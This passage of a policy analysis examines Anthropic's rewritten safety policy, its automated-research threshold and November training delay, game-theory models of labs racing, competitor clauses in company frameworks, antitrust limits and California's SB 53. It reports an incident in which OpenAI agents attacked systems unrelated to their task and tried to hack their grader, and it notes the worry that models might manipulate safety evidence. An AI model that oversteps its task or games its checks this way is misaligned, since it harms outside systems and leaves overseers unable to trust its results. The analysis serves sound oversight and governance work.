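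Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." It has also dropped an earlier warning point. The previous policy required the company to make an affirmative case that the risks were acceptable if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

Anthropic's plan for automated research consists mostly of actions. For example, the company will keep records of its AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It will also examine how its models behave and try to fool its own tests. The recommendation instead describes a result, which is that a developer should be able to argue convincingly that nobody with access, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that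 training has not given the models dangerous goals. AI systems may by then have produced much of the evidence for this, so the developer has to consider whether they manipulated it. A company could complete every action in the plan and still be unable to make this case.

A shared baseline would make the recommendation easier to meet. Anthropic bases the necessary level of security on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to guard against one another stealing their model weights, because a stolen model would still be subject to adequate safeguards.

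### How rivals' conduct can bind Anthropic

Appendix A of the policy connects the two layers by describing three scenarios in which competitors' behaviour would commit Anthropic to more than its own plan. Two of the scenarios concern "highly capable" models, which are those Anthropic concludes have crossed the automated research threshold.

The scenario called "Anthropic in the lead" applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment as needed until it does. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

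"Competitors have strong safety measures" requires strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic then has to match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, as best it can judge, and again has to delay until it can.

Under "general upleveling", Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a safeguard if there is strong evidence that even one competitor has one significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could copy it at a similar or lower cost. The promise does not necessarily include delaying anything in the meantime.

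Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all within a few months of building highly capable models, and one rival has poor safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead, and the scenario about strong safety measures doesn't apply because of the careless rival. Anthropic might still have to copy an easily adopted safeguard from one of the other two, but nothing in the appendix would require it to wait. This gap is consistent with Anthropic's reasoning, since a pause by one company would achieve least in this case. But it means the promises to delay would bind only when competition is weak or everyone is already careful.

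The other difficulty is evidence, since Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Companies keep much about their unreleased models and their security secret, and the appendix does not assign the decision to an outsider. If a regulator or external evaluator checked all the leading developers against a common minimum, Anthropic would have much better grounds for concluding that its competitors were safe and would find it much harder to claim that it could not tell.

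### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund write that they first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. Their biggest concern was the loss of the pause commitment, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, deploying such models would have done more harm to Anthropic's reputation. An actual pause would also have been a credible signal that the company considered the danger serious. They think a report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and then justifies the release will not attract the same attention.

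They also worried that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. They thought Anthropic could have made more commitments of its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability. Anthropic still set its own goals and graded its own progress, and its policy required independent review of the Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances. They added that if collective action was really the problem, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation.

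In Anthropic's favour, the rewrite did not lower any safeguard already in place. Williams and Freund valued the Risk Reports, especially their coverage of internal models, and the commitment to match better safeguards elsewhere. They judged the rewrite more kindly mainly because they compared it with the company's other options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which by its own account would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its models added. They thought the third option, dropping the promise and explaining why, was the best.

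The comparison is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, and they saw the escape clause as a reason to regret the loss of the old commitment less. But even a promise that a company may break gives outsiders something definite to hold it to. Under the new policy, Anthropic can go ahead with a model it considers dangerous without breaking its word, as long as it explains its decision.

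### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The policy had its first serious test within nine months, when Anthropic disclosed on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market flotation, that it had met the automated research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording from one filing to the next. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November amendment, it based its conclusion that it had met the threshold "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress.

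The *Financial Times* reported just before Anthropic's IPO that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary. Judging by the filing, this was the row on automated research. No single model triggered the activation. The day before the filing, Anthropic published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not crossed the threshold. That judgment can be consistent with the activation because the policy also counts an expected doubling in the pace of progress across models.

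METR's work suggests that the judgement was close. According to Zinner, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report with access to the unredacted text. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private figures that it was 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A threshold would be hard to enforce as a common rule if two well-informed groups cannot tell to within several months when it was crossed.

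The November determination is even harder to check because it rests on forecasts. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and its redactions prevented METR from publishing forecasts that METR had seen. However, a company that waited for proof instead of relying on forecasts would act too late, because faster progress shows up in test results only after the research that caused it is over.

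Meeting the threshold put Anthropic's own plan into effect, but the industry recommendations remained non-binding. Anthropic had already completed one item in its plan. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers, almost three months ahead of schedule. The system was meant to match or exceed everything that participants in Anthropic's public reward programme could find. On the rest of the plan, Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

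It is unclear whether the determination also triggered Appendix A. The appendix applies to highly capable models that exist or are imminent, and Anthropic's determination was about the pace of progress, not a specific model. Even if such a model was imminent, Anthropic would have struggled to show that no rival was close behind.

### The delay announced on 30 November

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay affects pretraining, the initial stage of training, and lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei said that no security incident or specific concern had prompted the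 decision.

News reports disagree about what Anthropic paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists pausing model launches among the company's voluntary practices. But the six-week period and the January review, as Ortutay and Lotz report them, apply to pretraining. Delaying pretraining normally delays a model's release too.

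Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as people intend. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic also began a trial in which, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

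None of these reports links the delay to Appendix A. The policy leaves Anthropic free to be cautious in other circumstances, and an April revision made explicit that it might pause even when none of the scenarios applied. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause whatever its rivals did, but it still delayed a model while they were close behind. That counts against the most cynical reading of the February rewrite. However, the delay was much less than the old policy had described. Anthropic alone chose its length and will decide in January whether enough has changed.

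Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Investors were not alarmed; Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. But one day's trading is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would fall behind technically, which was the danger it cited to justify dropping the pause commitment.

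In September, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026). But the reports of 30 November mention no competitor that matched the delay, though OpenAI published its own proposal for shared safety standards that day. Anthropic had not always been the more cautious company. In August, OpenAI introduced new safety practices because of its Astra model's hacking abilities, while Anthropic maintained that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

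After an earlier round of temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He also wanted companies to use the extra time to install serious preventive controls.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei announced the delay in the second of two essays about slowing AI development. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI was helping to build its own successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's, and tried to hack the program that graded their work.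 Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines.

In 2023, he thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models show such behaviour, and he argued that even an extra year or two to study it could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, rather than halting training.

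Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is to embed evaluators from outside bodies such as METR within companies. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has already taken this step on its own. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

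Embedded evaluators come first because the other steps depend on verification. A company that agrees to slow down needs some assurance that its competitors are slowing down too, and outsiders can learn little from a finished model about how quickly its developer is training the next one. Evaluators embedded at several companies could also supply the evidence that Appendix A calls for. By November, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a government declaration, had advocated similar steps.

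The November essay turned these ideas into five principles for legislation:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess the risks of commercial models and also of internal training runs.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would carry out mandatory tests.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with employee-like access would judge safety practices independently.
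- **Speed limits.** A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one, so that AI could not improve itself without a break.
- **Pacing.** The law would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Pacing would restore something like the old pause commitment and apply it to everyone. The speed limit goes beyond anything in the 2023 policy, and Anthropic's own trial lasts less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposes for such a limit. Lotz reports that Amodei also wants any federal law to be "primarily" a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic had recently circulated a draft bill that would have overridden a good deal of state law. In October the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic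 Versus Anthropic* that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping export controls. He opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He accepts that compliance would be difficult to check. In November he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Cooperation and export controls can conflict. American companies can spend less time on safety without losing their lead if that lead is narrow, but China has less reason to slow down if the United States is using the time to stay ahead.

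### The November statement and the race to the top

Anthropic's critics wanted more than pacing. Nolan reports that, days before the company's shares began trading on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build ever more capable AI).

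The Future of Life Institute also addressed that practice in a statement published on 18 November. The signers condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself and called for limits on the company's political influence. According to Techkoll, they included the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and the Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage.

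Tegmark, a campaigner, was not the only one to make this charge. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus in October and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that self-improving AI was the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. He also understood the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would take on embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, but would leave the rest of its pacing plan until the whole industry took part. The training delay a month later went somewhat further than his reading suggested.

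Amodei defends the company with the idea of a "race to the top". He argues that if Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible, competition for staff, customers and good publicity will push other companies to adopt it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He admits that the leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but also speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. In his view, Anthropic's record, including occasions when it gave up revenue or part of its lead, justifies the strategy.

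The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for his view. Rivals followed Anthropic with their own, some copied its classifiers for biological weapons, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU drew on the same ideas. But companies could adopt these practices without giving up a model. The pause commitment required a greater sacrifice, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that other leading developers had retreated from such commitments too. Williams and Freund had warned that others might follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments, although the reviewers' findings do not establish that its example caused the retreat.

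## Competition between labs

Four leading developers have weakened their commitments to pause. They need not have been reckless to do so, because a lab that wants everyone to be careful can still gain by being slightly less careful than its rivals. Two small games show when this incentive leads labs to take less care and how a shared baseline changes it. The payoffs are invented and represent everything a lab cares about, including money, reputation and the safety of its own staff and systems.

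### When skipping safeguards pays

Suppose two labs are each about to release a model that needs safeguards. Keeping the safeguards takes money and time. For example, Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced for its most capable models in August 2026 adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. Each lab has to choose whether to keep its safeguards, without knowing what the other will do.

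| | Lab B keeps its safeguards | Lab B skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps its safeguards | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A skips them | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If Lab B keeps its safeguards, Lab A gets 4 points by skipping its own and 3 by keeping them. If Lab B skips, Lab A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by keeping. Either way, Lab A gains a point by skipping, and so does Lab B. So both skip and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept their safeguards. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A joint promise doesn't solve it, because each lab still gains a point by breaking the promise.

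If a regulator enforces a shared baseline, a lab that skips its safeguards has a probability *d* of being caught and given a penalty worth *F* points, so the average penalty for skipping is *d* × *F*. Before any penalty, skipping gains a lab one point whatever its rival does, so keeping the safeguards is better whenever *d* × *F* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 3, the regulator has to catch more than a third of offenders. If it catches half of them, a lab that skips can expect 2.5 points against a careful rival and −0.5 against a careless one, compared with 3 and 0 for keeping its safeguards.

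If the penalty is worth less than a point, even certain detection won't deter a violation. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is probably worth much less than a point to a large lab, although lost customers and bad publicity would add to the penalty.

Labs also compete with the same rivals release after release, so the threat of retaliation can partly substitute for regulation. Suppose each lab keeps its safeguards until it sees the other skip them, and then skips them for good. A lab that skips first gains one point in that round, but once its rival responds, both labs get 1 point per round instead of 3. If the rival responds in the next round, staying careful is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is always at least a third. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, that chance has to be about 58%, because the careless lab gains its extra point twice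 before it loses anything. And if both labs expect one last, decisive release, neither has a reason to be careful in that round, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters them from skipping safeguards in earlier rounds.

### When information is enough

A lab that skips alone might get 2 instead of 4 because large customers avoid it, or because accidents with its own model hurt it more than the extra speed helps. Each lab then does best by copying the other. With a careful rival, a lab gets 3 by keeping and 2 by skipping, while with a careless one it gets 0 by keeping and 1 by skipping. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

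A lab's choice now depends on the probability *p* it assigns to its rival keeping its safeguards. Keeping its own safeguards has an expected value of 3*p*, and skipping them has an expected value of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Keeping them is better when *p* is greater than one half. For example, a lab that is 60% confident in its rival expects 1.8 from keeping its safeguards and 1.6 from skipping them, while at 40% the values are 1.2 and 1.4.

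Trustworthy information about a rival's plans can therefore be enough to make a lab careful, even without a penalty. The information has to come from someone other than the rival, because even a lab that plans to skip does better if the other lab is careful (2 rather than 1), and so has a reason to claim that it will be careful too. An external evaluator with access to both labs would be more convincing. Small penalties also help. If skipping carries an expected penalty of half a point, the probability a lab must assign to its rival being careful falls from one half to one quarter.

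It is unclear whether the leading labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold, and in November Anthropic delayed its next model. Both had rivals close behind, so their decisions are hard to explain as a pure prisoner's dilemma. But OpenAI acted after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and its monitoring had not been running on that model. The incident gave OpenAI in particular a stronger reason to be careful, which may have moved its payoffs closer to a stag hunt for a while. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident, along with early evidence about its Astra model, as the background to the new safeguards.

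Theorists disagree about the payoffs too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing increases several kinds of risk and makes opponents more likely to race, and that people may overestimate the value of winning. If that is right, a lab has less to gain by skipping safety measures than it thinks.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much more pessimistic conclusion that players in its model race however large the catastrophe would be, because the winner gains so much and the catastrophe is shared so evenly. In a rough two-lab version of the logic, if Lab A is convinced that Lab B will cause the disaster anyway, Lab A expects the same harm from it whether it races or waits, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice. If Lab A thinks that Lab B would wait,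 Lab A's own choice affects the risk, and the size of the disaster matters again. The disagreement therefore depends a good deal on what labs believe about each other, which outside verification can change.

### The racing model

In reality, there are more than two labs, and each chooses how careful to be, not just whether to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both features. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

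A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much the other teams mind losing depends on their enmity, *e*. At an enmity of 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth the team's safety level times the enmity, *e*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and the cut makes those wins more dangerous. The two effects balance at a safety level of *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), and teams choose 1 if that figure is above 1. With *μ* at 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and five teams each choose one fifth.

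Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability, or everyone's. With *μ* at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
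| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them usually make disaster more likely. However, adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk. When everyone's capability is known, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes only enough care to have a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, and if the runner-up is level with it, it takes none. Similarly, one of the promises to delay in Anthropic's Appendix A applies only while Anthropic has a clear lead.

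This is consistent with the stag hunt, in which information makes labs safer, because the information is different. Armstrong and colleagues consider what happens when teams learn how capable their rivals are, whereas the labs in the stag hunt need to know whether their rivals are keeping their safeguards. A baseline should therefore have evaluators confirm that a lab meets the minimum without telling its competitors how close its next model is. This is awkward for embedded evaluators, who would see both the lab's safeguards and its progress.

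Several of the model's assumptions fit today's labs poorly. The model's race has one finish line and one winner, whereas the leading labs release new models every few months and several sell them at the same time. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice a lab in fourth place can also release a dangerous model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster harms every firm equally. The Hugging Face incident damaged OpenAI's own research systems and an outside company's, but not its rivals'. Unequal harm gives a lab a private reason to be careful. Customers, courts and regulators give it others, and the model leaves all of these out.

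The assumption that the race between labs has a single finish line may become more realistic. If AI takes over most AI research, a small lead could grow quickly instead of lasting a few months, and labs that expect this would have more reason to treat the next release as decisive.

### What makes cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, looked for ways to change the incentives labs face instead of working out how labs would act under fixed ones. They argued that the usual reasons companies make safe products (customers, liability and regulation) are all weaker in AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the people it might harm aren't customers. They compare this with a car that has faulty brakes, which also endangers pedestrians and other drivers.

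The paper lists five factors that make cooperation more likely. Four of them correspond to payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma above, so readers can change one payoff at a time and see the effect.

| Factor | Payoff it changes | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both labs keep safeguards | 3 becomes 5 | A lab keeps its safeguards if its rival does |
| Low advantage | A lab skips alone | 4 becomes 2 | A lab keeps its safeguards if its rival does |
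| Low exposure | A lab keeps them alone | 0 becomes 2 | A lab keeps them if its rival skips, but is still tempted to skip if its rival keeps them |
| Shared downside | Both labs skip | 1 becomes −1 | A lab keeps them if its rival skips, but is still tempted to skip if its rival keeps them |

The remaining factor, high trust, is the probability *p* in the stag hunt. It doesn't help in the original prisoner's dilemma, where a lab that is certain its rival will be careful still gains by skipping. Making the shared disaster worse doesn't remove that temptation by itself either. Trust and warnings work best after something else, such as a penalty or a loss of customers, has reduced what a lab gains by being the only one to skip.

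Askell and colleagues suggest four strategies: correcting misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. A baseline with outside checks addresses the last two fairly directly.

Their analysis depends on a first-mover advantage, which they admit may not exist, since a follower can learn from the leader's research and wait for the rules to become clear. They also assume that companies care only about profit. They find this implausible but useful as a worst case, and warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling. Their analysis fits today's labs better than the racing model does in allowing for a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead without ever reaching an end. The pressure to cut corners in such a race is greatest when the gaps between companies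 are small, as they are between the leading American labs.

The paper's analysis of cooperation between private companies applies less well now that governments treat the lead over China as a national interest. A lab that trusts every American competitor may still doubt that Chinese labs will keep the same safeguards.

### Competitor clauses

Some company frameworks explicitly account for rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that such a model could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that type of capability. It must announce the change, which must not meaningfully increase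 the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support its claim that they are.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system. The next sentence of OpenAI's announcement gives conditions that make the clause considerably narrower than that statement suggests on its own. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause also covers rivals' unreleased models, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could rigorously confirm what safeguards those have.

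Another part of OpenAI's framework allows it to consider rivals' behaviour, with fewer conditions. When its internal safety group judges whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, the group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. This doesn't formally lower a requirement, so OpenAI doesn't have to declare that it has lowered one. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary.

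In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties in California and the EU, and stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document's section on accepting risk refers to the scale and probability of harm and the strength of the safeguards, and does not mention rivals. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which it said dated from 2023. When it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, OpenAI still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. The competitor clause in that version covers Critical models, which the same framework calls severely dangerous even during development, so whether OpenAI keeps the clause in the rewrite matters more than it did in 2025.

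Google DeepMind's counterpart is the statement that its measures protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes it from the September 2025 version of Google's framework, and Google kept the wording in the April 2026 version. The statement gives Google a reason to follow its rivals, but it sets no trigger for doing so, no duty to confirm or announce anything, and no lower limit on safeguards. OpenAI's clause more explicitly permits weakening safeguards, but unlike Google's statement, it contains conditions that an outsider could at least partly check, such as whether OpenAI announced the change.

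### How small steps add up

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could collectively weaken standards over time. Risk can creep upward because each lab's release raises the baseline for its rivals. Suppose two labs each allow a new model to be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest model a rival offers, and both use the full allowance. If the first lab's existing model has a risk of 100, the next five releases have risks of 110, 121, 133, 146 and 161.

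Risk has risen by 61% after five releases and more than doubled after eight, although neither lab has broken its rule. If the labs measured the 10% limit from the original risk level of 100 instead, the second release would exceed it.

OpenAI's clause would not produce exactly this sequence, because OpenAI has to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to. But that condition concerns safeguards, and a much more capable model with slightly better safeguards can still be more dangerous. Several careful companies with similar clauses could also lower their safeguards until they were all only slightly more protective than the least careful company. A shared baseline would stop this decline at a known level if it also covered the least careful company.

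There are still good reasons for such clauses. When a lab's model refuses questions that a rival's model already answers, it inconveniences legitimate researchers for little benefit and may send customers to the careless rival. An explicit clause is also more honest than an unconditional promise that a company quietly abandons under pressure. OpenAI's clause requires it to announce the change, which would at least warn governments that safety practices in the field were getting worse.

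In the repeated game, each lab stays careful because it expects the other to respond if it skips safeguards. A lab that keeps every safeguard whatever its rivals do gives them no such reason to be careful. OpenAI's clause could act as a mild threat, since a rival that skipped safeguards would face a less constrained OpenAI. But the public would bear much of the punishment. A regulator's fine would deter the same behaviour without making any model more dangerous.

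A clause can also commit a company to raising its safeguards in response to rivals, as when Anthropic promises in Appendix A to match safeguards that its rivals have shown to be practical. Companies could combine the two approaches by raising their safeguards in response to rivals at any time, but lowering them only as far as a shared minimum.

### What rivals may agree

Even if labs would gain from agreeing to be careful together, competition law limits what they can agree to. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses, so a lab has to worry about lawsuits from its customers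 as well as from the government.

A concern for safety does not automatically exempt an agreement between competitors from US antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding competitively. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

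Some kinds of cooperation carry little antitrust risk. Each lab can decide on its own to delay a model or add safeguards, and announce it publicly. Labs can usually share details of vulnerabilities and attacks, develop common tests, and help write technical standards through an open process, as long as they don't discuss prices or product plans. They can also lobby together for a law. The risk is much greater if they agree on release dates, agree to cap the computing power they use for training, or jointly refuse to deal with a lab that won't join. An agreement to hold back any model that fails a common safety test falls in between, and a court would probably look closely at who designed the test and whether it kept smaller competitors out.

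An agreed minimum can also do harm if it becomes a maximum. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on technology for cleaning diesel emissions. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. All three companies could clean emissions better than the law required, but they had assured one another that they would not compete to do so. An AI baseline has to leave each lab free to exceed it, both for safety and to comply with competition law.

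Both Amodei and OpenAI want government help with coordination. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, called for collective action among labs and government measures that "facilitate monitoring and coordination". It left specific proposals on pacing for later. The simplest form of help would be a law that sets a minimum standard, because labs can obey the same law without making an agreement with one another.

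Existing American law offers two models for a narrower exemption. Under a 2004 act, a standards organisation that notifies the government of its work faces ordinary antitrust damages instead of triple damages, and courts have to weigh the benefits of its standards. The act doesn't protect the organisation's member companies, and it would not cover a pact to slow development. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervised for national defence, which includes emergency preparedness. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic so that companies could coordinate medical supplies. A similar agreement on pacing would need the attorney general to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could achieve its purpose, and it would not protect the labs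 from European competition law.

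## Laws built on company frameworks

Three laws now set common duties for frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, with its code of practice. All three build on the company safety framework, and each company still writes most of its own rules.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with a dangerous model but few sales has to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but doesn't need a framework.

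A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

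The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form outside AI models of this kind. A developer whose model coaches a novice in making a weapon therefore can't use this exclusion just because a rival's model does the same. Company frameworks that measure risk against rivals' models have no such limit.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or the safeguards. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any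 assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts as an incident only if someone dies or is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they breached Hugging Face's systems, so a similar breach would probably be reportable only under the deception clause.

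No state agency routinely tests models or inspects companies under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and the attorney general can sue. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on insiders reporting problems. The law bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, and large developers must give those staff a way to report concerns internally and anonymously.

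SB 53 only requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties. California has since tried to strengthen outside checks, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how independent organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

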